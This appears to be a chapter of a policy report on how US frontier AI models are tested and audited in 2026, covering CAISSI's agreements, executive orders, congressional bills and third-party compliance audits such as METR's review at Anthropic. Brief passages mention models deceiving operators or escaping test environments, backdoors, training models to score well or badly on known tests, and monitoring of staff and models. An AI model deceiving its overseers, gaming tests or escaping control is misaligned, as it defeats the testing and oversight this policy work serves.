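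## Testing in the United States: CAISSI, the White House and Congress

Like UK AISI, CAISSI tests models by agreement with developers, who often remove safeguards for the tests. The public learns far less about CAISSI's results than about UK AISI's. Since June 2026, the White House has taken over several decisions about testing, while Congress debates whether any of it should be compulsory.

### From AI safety to national security

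The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, as Mitchell (2026) recounts in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Leading companies volunteered to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the government's guidelines on tests and transparency reports.

When Commerce Secretary Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025, its responsibilities stayed similar, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, but the emphasis changed. The U.S. Department of Commerce told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI also had to examine foreign models for backdoors (hidden ways to make a model misbehave) and foreign influence, and to track how American AI compared with its competitors.

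This remit suits only part of a typical safety framework. The centre can check what a company says about biological weapons or hacking, but it has less reason to look at misalignment or automated AI research, where the worst dangers are hard to demonstrate because they come from models that nobody has built yet. UK AISI tested Astra's alignment as well as its hacking ability. This difference may be shrinking, since this year's incidents have made loss of control much easier to demonstrate and the centre has written guidance on incidents during training and testing.

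The second renaming, to CAISSI in autumn 2026, did not change these duties. The centre's senior officials came under different supervisors at about the same time, and that change is likely to matter more.

### What developers agree to, and what they can refuse

In early May 2026, CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) described them as a change in policy. The White House was already considering an executive order on how to evaluate advanced models before release.

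The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. According to the announcement, reproduced in OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers "frequently" gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other parts of the government can take part in the tests and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group.

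The agreements also support testing in classified settings, whereas the 2025 mandate referred to unclassified evaluations. This could give the government institute an advantage over a private tester. The biology trial uses only a harmless task, but government scientists with security clearances could judge whether the model's advice would also work on a real pathogen, and could compare it with information that the company isn't allowed to see.

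A developer can refuse nearly all of this. It can withhold a model or provide it with the filters on. The announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can also ignore the testers' findings and release the model anyway. The word "frequently" suggests that some developers keep their safeguards on for some tests. If so, CAISI may be measuring the filter and the model together.

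The government can change the terms too. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the centre's older partnerships, which OpenAI and Anthropic had made under Biden, had been renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Such agreements let the centre start work quickly, but they give no assurance that the next administration will want the same tests.

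### What the June order adds

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It sets up what it calls a voluntary framework, which is a procedure for government testing, not a company's safety framework.

The procedure starts with a classified set of tests for hacking ability, which the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop and maintain. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would count. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together. This early access is meant to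 help the partners protect critical infrastructure before attackers get the same abilities.

The order sets when American testing happens in a model's release schedule and uses a threshold written by the government rather than the company. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump had rescinded. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the scheme formally voluntary but sees it as building significant institutions for reviewing models before release.

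The scheme has large gaps, however. It covers only cyber capabilities, so the hypothetical biology company's model could help thousands of novices make a pathogen without becoming a covered frontier model. The company would have to rely on a separate agreement with CAISSI. The 30-day window is also a maximum, so a developer could comply by offering two days. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day window.

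The order doesn't mention CAISI. It only requires the other agencies to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST. The choice of agencies has drawn criticism because CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The NSA has the expertise to judge hacking, but it is an intelligence agency and doesn't usually publish its findings.

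The White House finished designing the scheme by its August deadline but didn't release it. The order classifies the tests and the threshold, though not the rest of the procedure. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, while policymakers who expected to see the details were given none. Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish it later. Companies that attended a White House meeting accepted the arrangement, but smaller developers were unhappy about not being informed, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

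The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on questions it had seen, and an attacker could learn which abilities the government fears most. Publishing the confidentiality rules and how a company joins the scheme seems much less likely to help an attacker, and it would let outsiders check whether the government treats small and large developers alike.

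### How voluntary is it?

The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Mythos and Fable in a letter to Anthropic, which then needed a licence to give even its own foreign employees access. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the extension as unprecedented.

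The two documents don't strictly contradict each other, since the letter relied on a different law. This kind of pressure probably produces more cooperation than UK AISI can count on. But it is a poor way to review safety frameworks, because the government can restrict a model without publishing any criteria or saying what the company should have done differently.

### Three directors in four months

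The centre's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026, Collin Burns, an AI researcher, lost the post of director after four days. The Washington Post reported that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Earlier that year, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

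Chris Fall resigned in July, three months after taking over. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department confirmed his resignation. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also been the centre's acting director since then, and the centre still had no permanent head in early November.

Most people who understand frontier models have worked for one of a few companies, so a rule against hiring them would exclude much of the available expertise. A former employee of a developer may well be the wrong person to review that developer's models, but the usual remedy is to keep them away from decisions about their former employer. Removing a director over one particular company looks more political, and it gives the next director a reason to consider how the White House will react to a finding on Anthropic.

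### Has the centre stopped publishing?

A week after the June order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI could continue its internal tests. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, the officials were increasingly worried that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

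There was another sign that the centre was losing influence. The White House left it off the list for "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse that coordinates work on software vulnerabilities and manages access to some advanced models, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

Members of both parties objected to the pause. In a letter on 30 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

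In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick with a longer list of complaints (Khanna, 2026). He asked what justified the departure of both directors, the reported removal of documents about CAISI's agreements with companies, and the reported block on CAISI's model assessments. He requested answers by 1 September.

The centre has continued to publish some research since the reported pause, although by November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it "has stopped publishing its research". NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the reported instruction. In July the centre and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, made by another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. NIST also lists an evaluation of GLM-5.3, which came out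 in August, and the centre has continued to issue guidance, including the November draft on measuring uplift.

These three models are Chinese, and anyone can download them. NIST's list includes no recent evaluation of an unreleased American model. Most likely, the pause covers the centre's reviews under its agreements with American companies, and officials either never meant it to cover Chinese models or soon exempted them.

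An innocent explanation for the difference is that a report on a model anyone can download reveals few secrets, while a report on an unreleased one may reveal a company's plans or a method of attack. But the difference also suits the administration, because a finding that a Chinese model is unsafe supports its policy towards China, while a similar finding about an American model might embarrass a company it is working with.

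Even the evaluations of Chinese models have apparently become narrower. The AI Action Plan told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points and to publish evaluations as appropriate. Khanna cites reports that the latest evaluations leave out the talking points. They still cover security. The joint assessment, for example, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive cyber operations.

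Reviewers of safety frameworks most need the missing reports on American models, because most of the published frameworks belong to American companies. An evaluation of GLM-5.3 can't help an outsider judge whether one of those companies was right to place its model below a threshold. Reports were also missing before the June instruction. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, but only a handful appear on NIST's list.

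### Closer to the White House

In October, The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would start reporting to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. Two former officials later described the new reporting line to the Associated Press as informal.

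Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the industry. The Associated Press article, as carried by ABC News, gives no example of this, but outsiders would struggle to find one because they seldom see the findings. Cairncross, who now helps to supervise the centre, was among the officials who told it to stop publishing them. The article compares the centre with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. CAISSI also runs tests, but it keeps most of the results private and cannot set binding standards.

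Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more than its present $10 million a year in funding. The argument about influence is fairly strong. CAISI was part of an ordinary department when the June order left it out, and a tester with direct access to Kratsios and Cairncross would be harder to leave out next time. The White House can also get a company's attention in ways that a small unit of NIST cannot. The argument about money is weaker, since Congress decides the budget and members of both parties were already asking for the centre to do more.

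Influence would help the centre most with testing, which mainly requires early access to models and someone in government who acts on the results. It would not make the centre a credible judge of whether frameworks are adequate or whether companies follow them. If CAISSI announced that Anthropic had broken its framework and OpenAI had not, readers would have to consider the White House's relations with both companies before believing it.

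### The Super Intelligence Force

The centre now also has to work alongside the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it will consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission leads it with him, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members, as Carter (2026) noted in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

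The force's job includes carrying out the White House's September accord with six developers. It began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline, which should fall in February 2027. It has told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). A task force cannot create new legal duties by itself, but the Federal Trade Commission can already sue companies that deceive consumers, so a company that made false public claims about its safety work could face a lawsuit.

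Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. In American finance, brokers pay for such an organisation to write and enforce rules for them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair, supervises it. Without similar supervision, an AI version would have the same conflict of interest as the Frontier Model Forum.

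### What Congress might do instead

Several members of Congress want to give federal review a basis in law. The main proposals differ considerably, and two do not yet have a published text. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in the House in June. Senate Republican leaders have been negotiating another bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a set of principles in October.

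| | Great American AI Act draft | Senate negotiators' draft | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Auditors | In dispute | The government and outside testers, using NIST standards; independent auditors check compliance |
| When | Twice a year | Before release | Continuously |
| Power to block a model | Apparently none | Yes, with a right to challenge it in federal court | Not settled |
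| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day | Not settled | Not settled; could be civil or criminal |
| Effect on state law | Overrides laws on developing models for three years | Overrides state laws on certain severe risks | Not settled |

The House draft is closest to the existing state laws. It would require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a framework, including the thresholds they use to decide whether a model poses a catastrophic risk. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The twice-yearly audits, reported in Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), would be twice as frequent as those in Illinois.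 Because the penalty is daily, the biology company, with revenue of $2 billion, could owe up to $90 million for a 90-day breach. The maximum penalty for a single violation in California is $1 million.

The Senate draft would impose a duty of care requiring companies to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, though negotiators were still discussing the limits of that power when Rozen (2026) described the talks in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The right to go to court would improve on present practice for both companies and the public, because the government would have to explain its reasons to a judge.

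*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators disagree mainly about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts. Cantwell, who is not part of the negotiations, has called for the national laboratories to run tests. Her own framework would divide the work by subject. An aide told Roll Call that tests related to biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while an outside tester might be better at finding out whether agents deceive their operators or escape (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). This division seems sensible, because secret information is useful for judging a weapon design but not for noticing that an agent has left its test environment.

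Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, both Democrats, have proposed an AI Safety Board with a 45-day rule for access to models, compared with 30 days in the June order. One expert attacking the biology company's filter for 40 hours a week would put in about 170 hours in 30 days and about 255 in 45, so only the longer period would be enough to repeat the company's 200-hour test. Adding a second expert would be a simpler solution, but the company would still need time to fix whatever the experts found.

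### Objections to overriding the states

The clauses that would override state laws face the strongest resistance. Trahan's office argues that standards for transparency, audits and whistleblowers belong at the federal level, and says state attorneys general could still enforce them. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the idea a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, even though several Democrats had helped write it.

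The critics' case against the House draft is not overwhelming if judged on today's rules alone. The draft's audits are stricter than anything in California or New York, and states could still regulate how people use AI models. Its three-year freeze on new state laws about how companies develop models is more worrying. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow almost 150-fold during the freeze. Updating the rules on development would depend on Congress, which rarely acts quickly.

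In September, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations asked the Senate for mandatory standards written by the government, independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Cantwell's framework meets the first two requests fairly well, at least in outline. The Senate negotiators' draft would not meet the third.

### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals has become law. Enterprise DNA (2026), a training company, reported that the House draft had stalled over the state law question and thought it unlikely to advance in this Congress. Gold (2026) wrote in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the Senate negotiators' bill was the most likely route to a law this year. By 29 September the Senate talks had reached a standstill.

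In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) report that Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee's chairman, told them the committee could take up a bill only in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November elections and the start of the new Congress. That session is now under way. Any bill that hasn't passed when it ends in early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

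The same deadline applies to a more modest bill, S. 3952, which the Republican senator Todd Young introduced with Cantwell's support. It would write the centre into law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards. Developers could still refuse a test, but the centre's existence and basic duties would no longer depend on the commerce secretary. Congress could also use the law to require the centre to publish its findings.

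## Checking that a company followed its framework: external auditors

The hypothetical biology company promised that hired experts would attack its filter for 200 hours before release, but they stopped after 120. UK AISI or its American counterpart could test the filter for weeks without discovering this, because nothing about the filter shows how long the experts attacked it. Someone has to read the company's records and question its staff. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out how an outside firm could do this.

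When the paper was written, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission external reviews of whether they followed their frameworks, but nobody had published practical guidance on how to conduct one. Since then, six companies have agreed with the White House to hire auditors, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028.

### From a promise to a finding

The auditor first lists the commitments in the framework and decides what would count as keeping each one. Even a commitment that gives a number can be ambiguous. For example, if five experts each spend a 40-hour week attacking the filter, they have done 200 hours of work, but the filter has been under attack for only one week.

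The auditor could grade each commitment as written, which is cheap but leaves a lot to interpretation. Homewood and colleagues also describe a more precise method, common in finance, which turns each commitment into controls, specific measures that the auditor can mark as present or absent. For the 200-hour rule, one control might be a contract that requires the full 200 hours, and another might be a sign-off that nobody can give until the hours are complete. A third method grades how well organised the company's processes are, usually on a five-step scale. That would suit the biology company less well, because a well-organised company can still stop a test early.

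Auditors usually test only a sample of the controls. Suppose the biology company's framework produces 40 controls and the company has broken two. An auditor who tests ten at random has a 56% chance of missing both. It would be safer to test the most important controls every time, including the 200 hours, and sample the rest.

Auditors cannot test compliance with some commitments. For example, Anthropic wrote in a 2025 version of its policy that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, so it would comply whether or not it sought that input.

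Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four types. The table shows what each might reveal about the missing 80 hours.

| Type of evidence | Examples | What the auditor might find |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes | The board heard that the filter had "passed expert testing" |
| Procedural | Internal reports, approval emails | The head of safety approved the filter five days before release |
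| Operational | Staff interviews, watching people work | A tester remembers stopping early because the release date had moved |
| Technical | System logs, test results | The attack sessions add up to 120 hours |

An auditor who saw only the first two types would probably conclude that the company had complied. The other two take more work to collect and are more sensitive. Staff have to give up time for interviews, and logs can reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. One study that Homewood and colleagues cite found that outside firms caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce the risk by making auditors read documents on site and recording which files they open.

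No type of firm has all the necessary skills. The big accounting firms have long experience of compliance work in other industries but know little about frontier AI, while specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research understand frontier AI but have little experience of compliance work. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two for a more ambitious review.

The company and the auditor also have to agree on who will read the report and what the company must do in response. The board would normally get the full version. The public might get a summary, a bare statement that a review took place, or nothing. Nuclear power stations disclose that their industry association has peer-reviewed them but keep the findings confidential. Confidentiality probably makes staff more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from telling a good result from a bad one.

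In the least thorough version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm looks only at structural evidence, the company announces that the review happened, and no release has to wait for the result. That review would miss the 80 hours, and even if it found them, the company would not have to delay a release. In the most thorough version, the auditor uses all four types of evidence every year and publishes a summary, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. Both count as outside reviews, so readers learn little just from knowing that a company hired an auditor.

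### How sure the auditor can be

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show such differences. They range from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Near the lowest level, an auditor might accept the biology company's logs as genuine. Near the highest, it would need to receive the logs as the experts worked, or have some other way to tell whether anyone had edited them.

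Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) have mostly used outsiders for narrower jobs. The FMF's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes assessors who check a developer's own tests, test a model by different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. Checking the developer's tests comes closest to reviewing whether a company followed its framework, because the assessor can ask whether the tests met the company's internal requirements. For example, an assessor could notice that the biology company had recruited 60 novices instead of 100. But *Third-Party Assessments* does not cover compliance with regulations or wider auditing practices.

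It also recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". That is sensible for a biologist repeating one test, but it seriously limits an auditor, who is unlikely to find a broken promise that nobody mentioned if they receive only the papers needed to confirm a claim. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges a related problem: documents show how a company meant its safeguards to work, but may not show how they work in practice.

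In its August 2025 report, the forum said that few organisations could do this work well and that no standards existed for it.

### METR at Anthropic

METR went much further in its 2026 work at Anthropic, checking how the company had judged itself against one important threshold. This was not a full adherence review, because METR did not cover every commitment in the company's policy.

According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic's policy treats the threshold for automated AI research as met if the company's models improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speedup. The threshold is also met if Anthropic expects this to happen.

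METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on computing power, staffing, and the test scores of released and unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could also refuse individual requests, although METR got more than it had expected.

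Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

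METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

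Anthropic's reason for the redactions is reasonable, and arguably a safety reason too, since faster competitors would make the problem worse. But the redactions prevent readers from judging whether they would have drawn METR's conclusion from the same evidence, even though they know how confident METR is. Other industries usually solve this by letting a regulator read the full report. No regulator automatically receives METR's, though the Code of Practice requires companies to include available reports from outside evaluators in their Model Reports.

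### Two versions of a risk report

On the same day, METR published its review of what Anthropic had written about this threshold in August. In the public version of its Risk Report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still short of a doubling. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. According to Brinsa, its central estimate there was just below a factor of two, and Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

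METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. At that rate, a year of work produces about 11 days less progress than two years at the old pace. The public statement was therefore accurate on this indicator, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the company was to doubling its pace. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration.

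In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not.

An auditor could not have called this a breach, because the policy defines a doubling but does not set a single way to measure it. Depending on the method, the result can be well below two or well above it. The biology company's rule is much easier to audit, because anyone with the logs can add up the hours.

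Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raises a more general form of this problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk of losing control of AI, because companies do not yet make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly check. This is a good reason to expect little from audits of the hardest questions, but it is less of an obstacle to checking whether a company ran a promised test before a release or gave its board a promised report.

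In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the same part of Anthropic's earlier Risk Report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

The terms of these reviews have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covers another part of the August report and is based only on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but readers would not have known about the review if Anthropic had vetoed it.

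On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings but cannot stop METR from publishing its conclusions. This is much more access than "the minimum information necessary", which Anthropic's own industry body had recommended 14 months earlier.

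### Anthropic declares the threshold met

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and made its statements about the threshold in documents for investors. On 2 November, three days before METR published, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

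The day before, Anthropic had released documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, stating that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed only the company's safety pages could have missed it.

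It isn't clear how much METR influenced this. The evaluators had been asking Anthropic's researchers about acceleration since August. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment in which Cotra wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed. But Anthropic also had its own data, and a company selling shares has strong legal reasons not to conceal a material risk.

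Basing a declaration on expectations is cautious, since test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, but it also makes the declaration harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and the forecasts that METR saw were among the redacted material.

The declaration gives a future auditor some specific things to look for. Anthropic's policy includes a plan for "eyes on everything", under which the company would record critical AI development activity and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. An auditor could pick a week and ask for the records. Anthropic also aims to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its established bug-bounty programmes put together, which an auditor could check by counting the jailbreaks each group found. An auditor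 would find it much harder to judge whether the company had kept its promise of ambitious security research.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 extends outside review to more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it, but FMF members Microsoft and Amazon did not.

The accord has four layers of control. An internal team monitors risks, the company sets up technical controls, an outside auditor or evaluator checks whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board oversees the findings and the response. Each layer is presumably meant to catch what the previous one missed. At the biology company, the internal team might overlook the missing hours, the auditor would find them in the logs, and the board committee would make the chief executive finish the test.

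The original text had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those that the companies agreed with the Super Intelligence Force in December:

| What each company should do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
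| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check whether it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

Companies have to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will presumably use, which is slightly awkward. This order could be an advantage if companies let their auditors comment on the standards, but an auditor that helped to write the controls would be assessing its own work.

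Stan also points out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company can therefore meet its December commitment just by signing a contract. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties or designated enforcement body, and does not require companies to publish their auditors' findings. It also does not specify how much evidence an auditor must see, so the cheapest type of review might well be enough.

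Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could fulfil the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assessment and would benefit from stricter rules on who may provide it, but the criticism is correct. The accord would be more useful if it at least required companies to publish the auditor's name, the scope of the audit and the kinds of evidence the auditor saw, none of which would reveal a trade secret.

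### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor, normally pays it, and can replace it the next year. Homewood and colleagues note that auditors can be too generous because they want to keep large clients, and that the pressure is greater on small audit firms because one client may provide much of their income. If the biology company paid $3 million a year, a big accounting firm could easily afford to lose the contract, but a specialist firm with revenue of $5 million could not.

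Reputation, however, gives auditors a reason to be strict. An auditor that approves a company shortly before a disaster will find it harder to win other clients, and companies often want an auditor that people respect. But this incentive works slowly, and only if outsiders find out that the auditor was wrong.

There is good evidence from pollution auditing that the way auditors are paid matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this for some factories. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if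 their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. It also involved measurements that a second inspector could repeat. Anyone with the logs could likewise repeat an auditor's count of the biology company's testing hours, but two honest auditors might disagree about whether a safeguard was "appropriate". Random assignment would also be difficult with so few qualified firms.

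The United States adopted a less radical remedy for financial auditing. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from selling it other services than from auditing it. Congress responded with a law under which companies still pay their auditors, but independent members of the company's board hire them. The law also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

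AI companies could copy parts of this quickly. The accord already calls for an independent board committee, which could hire the auditor so that executives don't choose who examines their decisions. Companies could also refuse to buy consulting from their auditors. Setting up an official inspector of auditors would take longer, and so would accreditation, because somebody first has to decide what a competent AI auditor should know. No public body currently inspects or accredits auditors of frontier frameworks.

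Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, but said when announcing this that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). A pool would be fairly easy to set up with six signatories. If each paid in according to its revenue, and someone other than the companies chose the auditors, no auditor would lose income by upsetting a company.

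METR avoids part of the problem because it takes no fee from Anthropic. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators also rule out owning its shares or depending on it financially. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, too close to the company and entirely dependent on permission that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such close friendships among a client's staff would probably have to leave the audit.

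METR's record is some evidence against the strongest version of this criticism. Its staff twice said publicly that Anthropic's reports on automated research had fallen short, even though they needed Anthropic's cooperation for the next review. The point about permission is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that some regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot ask its supervisors to leave. Gyges implies this difference by contrasting METR with a government regulator.

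### What happens to staff who talk

Auditors also depend on employees, who often know about a problem before it appears in any document. But the tester who remembers stopping after 120 hours has several reasons to keep quiet. Homewood and colleagues mention fear of retaliation, doubt that speaking up would change anything, and worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Employees who own shares may also lose money if a release is delayed.

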